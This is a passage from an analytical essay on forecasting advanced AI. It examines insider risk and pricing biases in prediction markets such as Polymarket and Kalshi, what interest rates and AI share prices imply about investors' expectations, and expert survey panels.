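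In the other cases, the evidence is the timing of the bets. Observers flagged Polymarket wallets that had bet successfully shortly before OpenAI launched its web browser, and similar bets before the release of GPT-5.2. Polymarket's trades are public, but many accounts appear only as a string of letters and numbers, so few people can tell who made a suspicious bet.

Looking for suspicious winners after the event will always turn up some lucky guessers. Suppose 1,000 accounts bet on the date of a launch. Ten belong to insiders, who are right, and a fifth of the other 990 guess correctly. Only about 5% of the 208 winning accounts then belong to insiders. Restricting the search to new accounts that made one large bet would raise that share, but it is hard to know by how much, because a famous launch also attracts new customers who bet on nothing else. Some winners may have found a public clue,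 as the bettor on the Nobel Peace Prize seems to have done.

So an exchange has good reason to investigate the flagged wallets, but a flag is weak evidence against any one account. The flags are also a poor guide to how common insider trading is, since a careful insider would avoid them by using an old account and making several small bets.

Spreads offer a different kind of evidence, because market makers who fear insiders should charge for the risk. In the simple version of Glosten and Milgrom's model, where a share m of traders know the outcome and the rest buy or sell at random, the bid and the ask satisfy

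(odds at the ask) / (odds at the bid) = ((1 + m) / (1 − m))²

where the odds at a price p are p / (1 − p). One can therefore work backward from a spread to the share of informed traders that would justify it.

For Polymarket's AGI contract in June, with a bid of 12 cents and an ask of 13, m is about 2%. For Huang's return to Nvidia, m is 10% for the end-of-November deadline, 5% for December 2026 and 1% for December 2027. One would expect this pattern if insiders were mainly a danger in contracts that settle soon. In mid-November, Nvidia's directors might well know whether they would reappoint him by the end of the month, but they could hardly know whether they would do so by the end of the following year.

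These figures are only a rough guide. A market maker with no competition can charge more than it needs to, which may explain why the spread on the contract for an Anthropic valuation of $2.00 to $2.25 trillion implies that a third of traders knew the outcome. Payments for posting offers have the opposite effect, because they let people quote a narrower spread. A direct measurement would follow the people who post offers in AI contracts and add up what they lose around each announcement. The nearest equivalent, the study of Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts, found that market makers made a profit, but no one trading those contracts has advance knowledge of a company announcement that will decide the outcome.

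### What the rules forbid

Kalshi's "any company" contract bars anyone who holds material, non-public information about the question from trading. It also bars employees of the organizations whose reports settle it, which include 19 news outlets. The second ban makes sense because the wording of a news story could decide the outcome. The list of sources also includes the word "company", which seems to mean the company making the announcement, so its employees may be barred under both rules.

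If people obey the first ban, it keeps out most engineers at the leading laboratories, who probably know something material about whether a company will soon claim AGI. According to The Information, AI companies have also tried to stop their own employees from betting. They have an obvious reason, since competitors can infer a launch from a sudden jump in the price of a release contract.

Enforcement is easier on Kalshi, which knows its customers' names, than on an exchange where accounts are anonymous. But neither a ban nor an investigation would resolve the ambiguity of the announcement. An executive who never trades can still decide the outcome, and friends who guess what the executive will say may not count as insiders.

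The AGI contracts are too small to tempt many people. With $9,139 in liquidity, someone who knew that OpenAI would announce AGI the next day could have made a few thousand dollars at best, and perhaps much more by betting on the next model release. A subsidy would change this. If a sponsor deepened the market using an LMSR with a b of $10,000, and the price was 12 cents, an insider who learned of the announcement could make up to $21,200 by pushing the price almost to a dollar, mostly at the sponsor's expense.

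In return, the sponsor would learn about a press release a day before everyone else. The same payment might be worthwhile in a contract on a capability, where an insider could reveal weeks early that a model had passed a dangerous threshold. A sponsor who wants to know about AI's abilities should therefore settle the contract's wording before setting the subsidy. Extra money makes an announcement contract better at predicting announcements and more profitable for the people who write those announcements.

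## Records from real markets: accuracy, horizon and paid liquidity

Contracts on AGI are too few and too small to show whether prices are accurate long before a contract settles, or whether extra money would improve them. The record for elections, sports and the weather is much longer. Exchanges have settled hundreds of thousands of these contracts, and researchers can compare the prices with the results.

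Researchers usually test calibration by collecting every contract that traded at, say, 20 cents and counting how many paid out. If a fifth of them did, prices at that level were well calibrated. Studies often find that fewer than a fifth pay out, and that more than four fifths of 80-cent contracts do. Economists call this the favorite-longshot bias, because unlikely outcomes (longshots) are overpriced and likely ones (favorites) are underpriced.

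### Intrade before the crash

Page and Clemen tested their theory about prices long before a market resolves on data from Intrade, a Dublin exchange. They used 512,612 trades from 1,787 markets, which opened between 2002 and 2007 and lasted from four weeks to almost two years.

| Intrade markets | 20-cent contracts that paid | 80-cent contracts that paid |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.3% | 87.4% |
| Politics | 10.9% | 92.8% |

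These figures combine all horizons. When Page and Clemen separated trades made more than 100 days before settlement from later ones, the early prices were more biased, in politics and elsewhere. Maresca's figure of 4.7 to 10.9 points for the early bias looks like a misreading, since Page and Clemen show that comparison only in graphs. The 4.7 matches their gap at 20 cents across all horizons, and the 10.9 matches the percentage of 20-cent political contracts that paid, which doesn't measure bias.

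Page and Clemen also tested whether a trader could have profited from the bias. They identified the bias in the older half of their markets, then calculated that buying every contract above 50 cents and selling every contract below it in the newer half would have earned 9.55% on average. This profit disappears if the trader discounts future money at 25% a year, but remains if the trader's alternative is a savings account. So if waiting caused the bias, the traders must have been impatient or had much better investments available than a savings account.

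Intrade paid interest at a bank's rate on balances over $20,000, but the bias remained. This is a weak test of whether interest removes the bias, because smaller accounts earned no interest. Page and Clemen suggest that either the threshold was too high or the rate was too low.

### Kalshi and Polymarket

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) found a similar bias in Kalshi contracts that were about to close. They took 46,282 contracts that had traded at least $1,000 by April 2025 and recorded one price a day for up to ten days before closing. People who bought at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money. Those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

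The average error fell each day as closing approached, but the bias showed no downward trend. For every 10 cents added to the price, a buyer's average profit rose by about 0.4 cents, both ten days before closing and at the close. In an unbiased market, average profit wouldn't rise with the price.

The interest traders forgo on locked-up money is too small to explain a bias this close to settlement. At 4% a year, ten days' interest on 95 cents is a tenth of a cent, while the study's estimates imply that a 95-cent contract was underpriced by about 1.5 cents. Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce the pattern by assuming that traders disagree modestly and have a slight tendency to overestimate small probabilities.

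*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* covers longer horizons, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket through 2025. For each subject and horizon, it estimates a slope, the multiplier that converts a price's log-odds into the event's log-odds. A slope of 1 means prices need no such correction, and a higher slope means they are too close to 50%. The next table converts the Kalshi slopes into the probability implied by a 20-cent price, ignoring any general tilt toward YES or NO.

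| Subject | 12 to 24 hours before closing | 2 days to a week | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 11% | 7% | 8% |
| Sports | 19% | 19% | 8% |
| Cryptocurrency | 20% | 17% | 13% |
| Finance | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Weather | 22% | 16% | 13% |
| Entertainment | 23% | 18% | 21% |

Sports prices fit the theory about waiting, since they are nearly right in the last week and badly wrong more than a month out. Political prices don't fit, because they are as distorted in the last week as they are months earlier. In the paper's example, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before it closes should cost about 83 cents. Buying it would return 19% in a week on average, far more than any ordinary investment. Entertainment prices don't fit either, because they are close to right more than a month out even though traders' money is locked up for just as long.

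The political figures need some caution because the data contain only one presidential election, and contracts on the Electoral College are among the most distorted. If the favorites happened to do well that night, hundreds of related contracts would look underpriced together. Bürgi and colleagues found a smaller bias in politics than in most other subjects on the same exchange, too small to distinguish from chance. They counted each contract once a day, whereas the slopes in the table give more weight to large trades. Large political trades on Kalshi were made at especially distorted prices, which may explain some of the disagreement.

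Whether long shots are overpriced on Polymarket depends on how returns are averaged. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) examined 588 million trades up to March 2026 and calculated the return on contracts bought for less than 10 cents and held to settlement. Buyers lost 19.3% of all the money they spent, although the margin of error includes zero. The loss was 6.3% when each contract counted equally. When related contracts were grouped by event and each event counted equally, buyers gained 4.1%. For example, an election with forty long-shot candidates counts forty times under the second method and once under the third.

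Buyers of longshots lost money on cryptocurrency and politics but made money on sports. In the Tech category, where AI contracts would most naturally fall, the results again depend on how the purchases are weighted. Tech made up only about 1% of the money in the study. An analyst therefore can't use these records to derive a single correction for the price of an AI catastrophe. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* doesn't help with very unlikely events either, because it leaves out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents.

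### What else changes with distance

Traders usually know less about distant events, but that alone doesn't produce a favorite-longshot bias. A weather forecaster who knows only that it rains on 20% of days can say 20% every day and be perfectly calibrated. She will make larger errors than someone with a satellite image, but her forecasts won't be too high or too low on average.

Page and Clemen cite evidence that people start by giving every listed answer the same chance and then adjust too little. With ten possible winners, each starts at 10%, so the estimates for weak candidates end up too high. This bias should be strongest when people have little information to move them away from equal chances. It would make prices less accurate long before a market resolves, even if traders could withdraw their money at any time.

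Settlement errors can also distort the price. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening, and the exchange settles the contract the wrong way 3% of the time, whether or not the event happens. YES then pays out 7.7% of the time. A price of 7.7 cents would look perfectly calibrated, because these studies compare prices with settlements rather than with what actually happened.

The longer a question takes to resolve, the more time there is for something to happen that its definitions don't clearly cover, and heavy trading doesn't prevent this. Astral Codex Ten describes Polymarket contracts on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. Traders bet more than $100 million on them. He then wore a jacket that might or might not have counted as a suit, and the voters who settle disputes changed sides several times before deciding on NO.

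Another problem is that contracts enter a study only after they settle. A contract on whether something will happen before 2030 can settle as soon as it happens, but otherwise has to wait until the deadline. Say 100 such contracts opened at the start of 2025 at 20 cents each. If each event has a 15% chance, spread evenly over the five years, about three will have happened by the end of 2025. A study that stopped then would include only those three contracts, all of them winners, and might conclude that 20 cents was far too low a price.

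Prices don't always become more accurate as settlement approaches. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found that the price of a sports contract behaves like a probability in the middle of the contract's life but not in its final minutes. A comparison between near and distant prices therefore depends on where the near period starts and ends.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe test the theory about locked-up money more directly. Polymarket nets traders' positions in some markets, so betting against longshots there takes less cash. If the shortage of cash caused the bias, longshot buyers should have lost less in these markets, but they didn't. This is a reason to doubt that freeing cash would remove most of the bias, though it doesn't rule out the theory, because the markets with netting may differ from the rest in other ways.

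So there seem to be two problems. One grows with the horizon, as in sports, and might shrink if traders earned better returns for waiting. The other is present days or hours before settlement, when interest is worth almost nothing, so a sponsor who pays interest should expect it to help only with the first problem.

### Are heavily traded contracts better priced?

The main empirical challenge to subsidies comes from *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2008), by the finance professor Paul Tetlock (not the Philip Tetlock of the forecasting tournament). He studied TradeSports, an exchange for bets on sports and financial markets. A program recorded the exchange's order books about every half hour from March 2003 to October 2006. He used contracts that lasted a single day, so traders' money was locked up too briefly to matter much.

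Tetlock measured liquidity by the bid-ask spread, the size of the offers in the order book, and the volume traded. By all three measures, the favorite-longshot bias was about as large in liquid contracts as in illiquid ones.

He then asked whether liquid prices better separated events that would happen from events that wouldn't. A price of 90 cents is more informative than a price of 50 if both are well calibrated. But a simple comparison of liquid and illiquid prices could mislead, because traders may withdraw their offers when they expect news. The market would then be illiquid just before its price became more informative, even if the illiquidity didn't cause the improvement.

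To get around this, Tetlock used changes in trading on unrelated events. A basketball game can distract people from a contract on the Dow Jones index without revealing anything about share prices. When sports drew traders away from financial contracts, the financial prices became more informative. In a typical case, a contract with a 2-cent spread might trade at 75 cents, while a similar one with a 4-cent spread would trade at 83. The results for sports contracts were weaker. The only clear effect was that larger offers made prices less informative.

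Tetlock argues that people left offers in the order book without worrying enough about who might accept them. After a burst of trades during a game or a trading day, those who accepted offers made more than 1% at the expense of those who had posted them. Informed traders had to buy up all the old offers before the price could reach the right level, which took longer when there were more offers. A large LMSR creates the same obstacle by design.

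### Later evidence for and against

On Kalshi, people who accept offers now seem to be more naive than those who post them. Bürgi and colleagues found that people who accepted offers had an average return of −31% per contract, compared with −10% for people who posted them. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) examined 41.6 million trades and found that people who posted offers made money overall. On contracts about a single company or person, those people earned 1.91 cents per contract, even though some of the people they traded with had inside information.

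The sellers profited because buyers paid too much for YES on these single-name contracts at every price level, including near 50 cents. The sellers won 63% of the time, often enough to profit even though they lost more on a losing contract than they gained on a winning one. A contract on whether a particular laboratory will release a model by June would be of this type, so its YES price could be too high even when 50% looks like a reasonable guess. Tetlock's explanation therefore doesn't fit today's Kalshi, but his main finding might still hold there, because YES is still overpriced despite plentiful offers.

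Evidence on volume mostly supports him. Page and Clemen found no effect of volume on Intrade's bias. *The Extent of Price Misalignment* documents that, for months before a US presidential election, traders could buy a contract on one exchange and sell the same contract for more on another, including in heavily traded markets. Bürgi and colleagues divided Kalshi's contracts into five equal groups by volume and concluded that prices were no more efficient in the higher-volume groups, except in comparison with the lowest-volume group.

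Their estimates can also be read slightly more favorably. The next table shows the average error they imply in the final price of a cheap YES contract and an expensive one.

| Group, by volume | Average volume | Overpricing of a 5-cent YES | Underpricing of a 95-cent YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $1,500 | 2.2¢ | 1.9¢ |
| Second | $3,000 | 2.0¢ | 1.5¢ |
| Third | $7,000 | 1.7¢ | 1.1¢ |
| Fourth | $17,000 | 1.7¢ | 1.6¢ |
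| Highest fifth | $281,000 | 1.5¢ | 1.4¢ |

For cheap contracts, the error shrinks very slowly as volume rises. The busiest group has almost 200 times the volume of the quietest, but its 5-cent contracts are still overpriced by about two thirds as much. For expensive contracts, the error shrinks little after the first step up in volume.

No sponsor subsidized this volume. A famous event attracts fans along with analysts, and the fans' trades may cancel much of the accuracy that the analysts' trades add. A subsidy that attracted only analysts could improve accuracy more than these figures suggest.

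The studies also leave out markets that barely functioned. Tetlock dropped contracts with less than $100 in volume or spreads over 10 cents, and Bürgi and colleagues dropped those with less than $1,000 in volume. Their results suggest that more trading in an already busy market improves accuracy little, but they don't show what happens when a sponsor gets a market with an empty order book working. Lifetime volume can also be a misleading measure of activity. Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement of AGI had only eleven trades in six days, yet its lifetime volume of $78,000 would have put it in Kalshi's top fifth by volume.

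### What exchanges pay for

Exchanges pay people both for holding contracts and for posting offers. In February 2026, according to Maresca, Kalshi paid 3.25% a year on open positions and Polymarket paid 4%. Polymarket's stated aim was to "keep long-term pricing accurate." By July, Polymarket's rate had fallen to 3.25%. Not every market qualifies, so a buyer of a long-dated AI contract would need to check whether it does.

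The interest payment is small but can matter in a quiet market. A NO contract worth 88 cents with 203 days left would earn about 1.6 cents in interest at 3.25%, more than the 1-cent spread on the AGI contract in June.

The bias that Bürgi and colleagues measured on Kalshi fell by more than half between 2024 and early 2025, soon after Kalshi began paying interest. This is weak evidence that interest reduced the bias, because they studied only the last ten days before closing, when interest hardly matters. Kalshi also started offering sports contracts in January 2025, which changed both the questions and the customers.

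Bartlett and O'Hara describe two Kalshi programs that reward traders for posting offers. In the first, firms promise to quote prices on both sides in return for lower fees and different position limits. Susquehanna, a large trading firm, was reportedly the first to join. Several of its rivals stayed away, partly because they couldn't hedge the contracts they would end up holding. The second program is open to ordinary members and divides a small fixed sum each day among those whose offers improve the order book in selected markets. Kalshi has said that big institutions account for only about 5% of matched bids and more than 2,000 smaller market makers provide the rest.

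In a market where few people trade, daily rewards can exceed what market makers earn from overpriced YES contracts. Bartlett and O'Hara consider the rewards negligible by comparison, which is true in a busy market. But at 1.91 cents each, the 329 contracts traded in Polymarket's AGI market over six days in June would have earned a market maker about $6, or a dollar a day, which is a tenth of a $10 daily reward.

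Such a reward could easily keep offers in the order book, but whether it would also make the price more accurate depends on who accepts them. If nobody with a good estimate of the chance of AGI is looking at the market, the sponsor will have paid for a narrow spread around an uninformed price.

Some organizations sponsor markets for their own use and choose who trades in them. Tetlock lists the US Department of Defense, Google and the drug company Eli Lilly among those that have run internal markets, and says such markets can cover questions like the extent of a flu outbreak or the success of a new drug. These markets are usually small, but Page and Clemen's results suggest that this needn't make them more biased. In a quarter of the Intrade markets they studied, no more than 858 contracts were traded, each worth at most $10, and low volume didn't add to the bias. An AI company could run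 a market of this size among its own engineers.

### What a fair test would require

A sponsor can't judge these programs by comparing markets that receive payments with markets that don't, because exchanges choose which markets to pay for. A program will look better than it is if Kalshi picks markets that are already popular, and worse if it picks neglected ones.

*What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) proposes a fairer comparison. Researchers would separately record when each market gets a designated market maker, becomes eligible for rewards, and sees automated traders arrive, then compare it with similar markets that haven't yet changed. They would count a shift toward professional traders as a result of the programs, since the programs may have caused it. Dalen tested the method on simulated markets whose behavior was chosen in advance, so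 the resulting numbers are not evidence about Kalshi or Polymarket.

Dalen also warns that a narrower spread may not help everyone. For example, a program might narrow the displayed spread by 2 cents but reduce slower traders' trading costs by only half a cent, because faster traders take the best offers whenever news arrives. In an AI market, the slower traders could include the researchers whose opinions the sponsor most wants, since they have other work to do and won't be watching the order book when a laboratory publishes a result.

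Public data are enough to measure spreads, but measuring accuracy takes a very large number of contracts. Suppose 5-cent contracts are overpriced by 1.5 cents, as in Kalshi's busiest group, and a program halves the overpricing. Contracts at that price would pay out 3.5% of the time without the program and 4.25% with it. A test would need about 5,300 independent contracts with the program and as many without it for that difference to be twice its standard error.

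There aren't enough AI contracts for this test. By March 2026, Polymarket's entire Tech category had 4,308 contracts with any trading, at all prices, and they came from only 1,016 events. A sponsor would have to run the test on a subject with more contracts, such as the weather, and then decide whether people who bet on next week's temperature behave enough like people who bet on AI in 2035.

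## What bond and share prices say about advanced AI

Traders neglect distant AI contracts partly because their money can earn a return elsewhere while they wait. One such return is the interest rate on US government bonds, which investors set by trading in one of the world's most liquid markets, without a subsidy. If investors expected AI to transform or end the economy within 30 years, they should want a different return for lending money over that period. Some economists have therefore examined interest rates for signs that investors expect advanced AI.

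### Why a boom and a catastrophe should both raise rates

People have less reason to save if they expect to become much richer, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then, or if they expect to die before they can spend the money. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, concluded that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise sharply if investors expect either outcome.

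The simplest version of the argument uses the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g / σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move consumption between years. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1, which gives log utility. If consumption grows by 1% a year, the real rate is 2%. If it grows by 30% a year, their benchmark for transformative AI, the rate is 31%. A risk of extinction adds to ρ, so a 5% risk each year would raise the rate by about 5 percentage points.

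To test the link with growth, they used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so the yield is a real rate. When forecasters expected annual GDP growth to be one percentage point higher over the next ten years, real rates were about 0.6 points higher. Other versions, including some with ordinary bonds and inflation forecasts from up to 89 countries, also found a positive link. Estimates from changes over time averaged 0.53 points per point of growth. At that rate, raising growth from 1% to 30% would add about 15 points to interest rates, roughly half as much as in the Ramsey example, although no economy in the data has grown nearly that fast.

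The evidence on death is less direct. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Across 19 rich countries in the 1980s, people tended to save less where they thought nuclear war was more likely. Extinction should discourage saving even more than an individual's death does, because it leaves no heirs.

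### What a rate of 2.75% leaves open

In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real interest rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below 31%. He concluded that investors weren't strongly confident that another industrial revolution was coming soon.

Even a substantial chance of transformative AI should raise the 30-year real interest rate only modestly. Suppose the rate would be 2% without that chance, and that within ten years AI might either kill everyone or start a boom with growth of 30% a year. In either case, people would be dead or more than a hundred times richer when a 30-year bond paid out, so under log utility the payment would be worth almost nothing to them. Investors should therefore value the bond almost entirely for the case in which neither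 happens.

| Chance of a boom or extinction | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 80% | 7.6% |

The rate in March 2026 fits a 20% chance of transformative AI almost exactly. But if the rate would have been 2.75% without AI, the implied chance is zero, and if it would have been 1%, the implied chance is about 40%. So the rate is good evidence that investors don't regard transformative AI as nearly certain, but we can't use it to tell a 5% chance from a 30% chance unless we know what the rate would be without AI.

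Nobody knows very precisely what drives real interest rates. *What Next for r\*?* (Rachel, 2025) attributes a fall of about 5 percentage points in advanced economies' underlying real rates to changes in the supply of and demand for capital. In Chow and colleagues' regressions, expected growth explained at most about a quarter of the variation in rates and no more than a tenth of the variation in changes in rates. Chow and colleagues reply that an event as large as transformative AI should outweigh all other influences. That is convincing if investors are sure transformative AI is coming, but not if they give it a 20% chance.

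### Can a few worried investors move the rate?

An investor who expects human extinction in 2035 gains nothing from a bet that pays out then. But she can sell long-term bonds short, which means borrowing them, selling them, and buying them back later. If other investors start to share her fears in 2030, bond prices will fall and she will have five years to spend the profit. If the 30-year real rate rose from 2.75% to 4.75%, a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years would lose 44% of its value.

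This depends on other people changing their minds in time, as in Dow and Gorton's chains of traders. If they don't, the short sale is only a cheap loan, and it has the same collateral problem as a prepaid bet on the end of the world.

There may also be too few such investors. In their original post, Chow and colleagues wrote that rates are low either because transformative AI is far away or because markets are badly wrong about it. Markets could be wrong even if they are liquid. A few well-informed people with $10 million could dominate a prediction market on AGI, but they would hardly affect a bond market worth tens of trillions of dollars. Halperin notes that people in San Francisco are investing tens of billions of dollars because they believe AI will soon transform the economy. Even that is small compared with the holdings of pension funds, banks and governments that buy bonds for other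 reasons.

A rise in rates also wouldn't show whether investors expected a boom or a disaster, because either expectation would push rates up. This helps someone who only wants to know when transformative AI will arrive, since the two expectations don't cancel out as they might in share prices. But it is a serious drawback for a government deciding whether to restrict AI.

A more basic objection is that transformative AI might not raise rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues acknowledge two exceptions. If growth consists of new products that people badly want, an extra dollar could stay valuable however rich they become. Uncertainty about future consumption can also lower rates, because people save in case things go badly.

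The gains might also go to only some people. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca that models an economy in which AI automates most human labor. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero. If the model is right, a low rate isn't evidence that investors expect slow AI progress.

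### What bonds did when new models came out

We can study how interest rates change when news about AI arrives without knowing what rates would be without AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) did this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, using the release dates of major AI models. Their July 2026 update covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a model. They tracked bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after, partly because some outsiders see models before release.

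Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so investors were paying more for money in the distant future. Chow and colleagues' theory predicts the opposite if a release makes transformative AI seem closer.

Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus forecasts of when general AI will arrive to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The fall in yields came mainly around the 17 releases that seemed to bring AI closer, and yields showed no statistically significant change around the other 13.

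To see whether this could be luck, they repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates. The table shows how often chance would produce a change at least as large as the real one, after correcting for testing many bonds at once.

| Releases | 15 trading days each side | 30 trading days each side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| Forecast moved earlier (17) | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Forecast moved later (13) | 97.6% | 74.4% |

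The result for the 17 releases is fairly strong, but the long windows overlap and include much other economic news. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, in a period that contained only about 800, so many days belong to several windows. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to allow for the overlap. When they drop any three dates, the result keeps its direction but sometimes loses its statistical significance.

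Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, measured how the short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead changed in windows of only three days around 26 AI releases. They estimated this rate with four models that remove the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds. The estimates had risen by an average of 1.16 percentage points from their lows in 2020 and 2021, but during the AI windows they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, depending on the model.

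So the fall doesn't depend on long windows, and excitement about new models doesn't seem to explain why rates have risen. But the expected rate also fell by an average of 0.23 points around Federal Reserve meetings. Since it fell around both kinds of event while rising overall, something outside those dates must have pushed it up. That could be AI news that reaches investors in other ways, such as company earnings calls, or something unrelated to AI.

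The effect on yields may also depend on the kind of model released. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is hard to explain if all AI progress moves yields in the same direction.

### Why might good news about AI lower yields?

In a standard model that represents the whole economy as one typical person, the fall means that investors expect less growth, or think that extinction or limitless abundance has become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall, the average release would have to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points.

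Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points. Unless other news kept raising the chance between releases, investors in 2022 must have put it at 2.9% a year or more (about 59% over 30 years at 2.9%), then lost nearly all of that expectation as AI improved, which is hard to believe. The growth explanation also fits poorly with *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, in which Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from technology companies' spending on AI that expected growth is high, though very uncertain.

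Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether a change in the chance of an extreme outcome could explain the whole fall. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so if only its probability had changed, the prices of both should have moved by the same proportion. But long-term ordinary bonds rose more in price than inflation-protected ones, so investors must also have changed their minds about something else, possibly inflation.

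Yields might also fall for other reasons even if investors expect faster growth. AI might enrich the owners of AI companies but lower the wages of people who hold safe bonds, who would then want to save more. The rich also save a larger share of their income, so demand for bonds could rise if the gains went mostly to them. Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest instead, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, that AI makes government debt safer because faster growth would bring in more tax. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the cost of insuring against a US default, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

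The event studies therefore suggest that investors take AI's effect on the whole economy seriously, but they don't show what effect investors expect. They also make low interest rates weaker evidence that advanced AI is far off, since news of faster AI progress seems to have lowered rates.

### AI shares as insurance

Chow and colleagues consider shares in AI companies harder to interpret than bonds, even though shares look like a more direct bet. The company that builds transformative AI may not be publicly traded, a government may seize its profits, and extinction would make its shares worthless. Faster growth also raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits. In the Ramsey example with σ at 1, the higher rate exactly offsets the faster growth in profits, so share prices don't change. If σ is less than 1, share prices fall.

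Chen adds that people may buy AI shares as insurance. In the model described earlier, a sudden advance in AI makes the economy richer but the typical household poorer. The best protection would be a stake in the companies that gain most, but founders and early investors own much of them, and some may not exist yet. Households therefore buy publicly traded AI shares, which pay more after the advance, when households need the money. The table shows what they would pay per dollar of annual dividends.

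| Annual chance of the advance | Chance that it kills everyone | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 0.5% | 0% | $15.50 | $11.10 |
| 1% | 0% | $26.50 | $13.30 |
| 1% | 20% | $20.50 | $12.00 |

At a 1% annual chance with no risk of extinction, AI shares cost twice as much as other shares per dollar of dividends. Faster expected profit growth explains very little of this premium. If the household kept its usual share of the economy, Chen's formula would make AI shares only about 4% more expensive. The rest of the premium reflects their value as insurance against losing some of that share. A risk of extinction reduces the premium because the household can't benefit from the insurance if it dies.

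Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign of such buying around model releases. The S&P 500 and the share price of Nvidia, which makes chips for AI companies, mostly moved as usual, whether a release moved the Metaculus forecast earlier or later. Nvidia's price moves so much for other reasons that this result is weak evidence against Chen's theory.

The theory still shows how badly an analyst could misread a share price. Suppose a share will be worth $300 if the advance happens and $100 if it doesn't, and everyone puts the chance at 10%. Its expected value is $120. But if a dollar is worth 3.2 times as much to households after the advance as without it, as in Chen's main example, they will pay about $152. An analyst who ignores the share's value as insurance would infer a 26% chance. If households instead kept their portion of the gains, a dollar would be worth a fifth as much after the advance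 as without it, the price would be about $104, and the analyst would infer 2%.

A contract that paid $1 if the advance happened would be distorted in the same way, but traders would know its payoff. With a share, the analyst also has to guess the $300 payoff.

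## Asking instead of trading: expert panels, scoring without outcomes, and AI forecasters

An analyst who infers a probability from a bond or share price has to guess how much of the price reflects interest rates and insurance. It is simpler to ask people for their estimates of the probability. In the earlier example of a $500 study, an automated market maker could lose the sponsor up to $17,000. For $17,000, the sponsor could instead pay 170 AI researchers $100 each to fill in a survey.

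A fee avoids several problems with contracts. The researchers get their money now, so they don't have to lock any up until 2035 or wonder what a dollar will be worth after AGI. Nobody bets against them, so they can't lose to an insider. They can also forecast human extinction, since they collect their fees well before the outcome is known.

But the sponsor decides whom to ask. An engineer who knows something important can't contribute unless invited, whereas anyone with an account can buy a mispriced contract. A panel's estimate also stays the same between surveys. That matters less when the alternative is a thin market, such as Polymarket's AGI contract, which had eleven trades in six days.

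The biggest loss in moving from a market to a panel is the penalty for error. A panelist on a flat fee earns as much for a ten-second guess as for a week's work, and can exaggerate without losing money. A trader who wants to frighten the public about AI has to buy overpriced contracts, but a panelist can just write down a higher number. Scoring forecasts solves this when questions settle within months, and scored polls have matched or beaten markets in randomized comparisons. But a forecast about 2050 can't be scored in time to pay the forecaster for accuracy.

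### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a large panel on AI in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered the second survey: 97 who worked at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 who worked in industry. Another 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public also responded.

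The panel's headline figures are medians, so a think-tank researcher counts as much as the head of a laboratory, whereas in a market the richer of the two would usually have more influence.

The next table gives median forecasts from two surveys in spring 2026, both reported by the Forecasting Research Institute. The forecast of a harmful event comes from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the rest come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

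| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists | 80% | 80% | – |
| Median year for that, if it happens | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Year by which AI is as likely as not to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

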